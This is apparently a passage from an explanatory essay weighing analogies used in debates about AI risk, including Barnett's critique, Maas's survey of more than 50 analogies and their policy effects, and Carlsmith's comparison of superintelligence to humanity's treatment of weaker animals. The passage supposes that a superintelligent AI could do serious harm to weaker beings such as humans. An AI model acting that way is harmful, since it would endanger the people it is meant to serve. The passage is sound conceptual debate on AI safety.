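Barnett also accuses people who worry about AI of finding fault more quickly with comparisons that make AI sound harmless than with those that make it sound dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, has objected to comparing AI to Google Maps, because engineers designed Google Maps, while training produces AI systems in a very different way. Barnett agrees with her, but asks whether comparing humans to chimpanzees is much better, since chimpanzees didn't train humans on chimpanzee writing the way humans train AI on human writing.

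He offers a contrasting picture in which AIs are born into human society, learn from human data and spend their time working with people and keeping them company. The picture shows how easily choosing different accurate details can produce the opposite feeling, though he doesn't claim it is an argument.

Even a true comparison can be misleading. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) discusses the phrase "stochastic parrot", which critics use for language models because the models learn to reproduce patterns in text. The essay accepts that this is literally true of their training, but points out that ChatGPT can clearly do much more than repeat its training text.

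The choice of comparison can also influence policy. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, collected more than 50 analogies and argued that they affect which problems policymakers notice and which laws they think apply. For example, thinking of AI as a second species rather than a tool may lead a legislator to ask whether anyone should be allowed to create it instead of who is liable when it breaks.

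Carlsmith, who likes the analogy, also warned that it is far from airtight. According to *Analogy bank for AI safety*, an argument by analogy concludes that A leads to C by showing that B leads to C and that A is similar to B in the ways that matter. Here B is humanity, A is a superintelligence and C is serious harm to weaker beings. A and B don't have to be alike in every way, so a critic has to identify a difference that affected the outcome, and pointing out that computers don't eat isn't enough. If training can give AI lasting concern for humans, that would be such a difference, but the animal cases can't show whether it can.

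The best defence of the analogy is that it can show what is possible, which requires much less similarity than a forecast does. Many reassuring claims about AI rest on a general rule, such as that nobody does serious harm without hatred, that intelligent beings become kind, or that the strong look after those who are useful to them. The moas, the whales and the broilers refute these rules, even if AI turns out to be nothing like a human. The claim that AI will be safe because developers will train it well doesn't rely on any such rule, so the animal cases don't refute it.

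Optimists can use the same defence. Dogs show that humans can shape another mind so that it is usually gentle with people, including small children it could easily kill.
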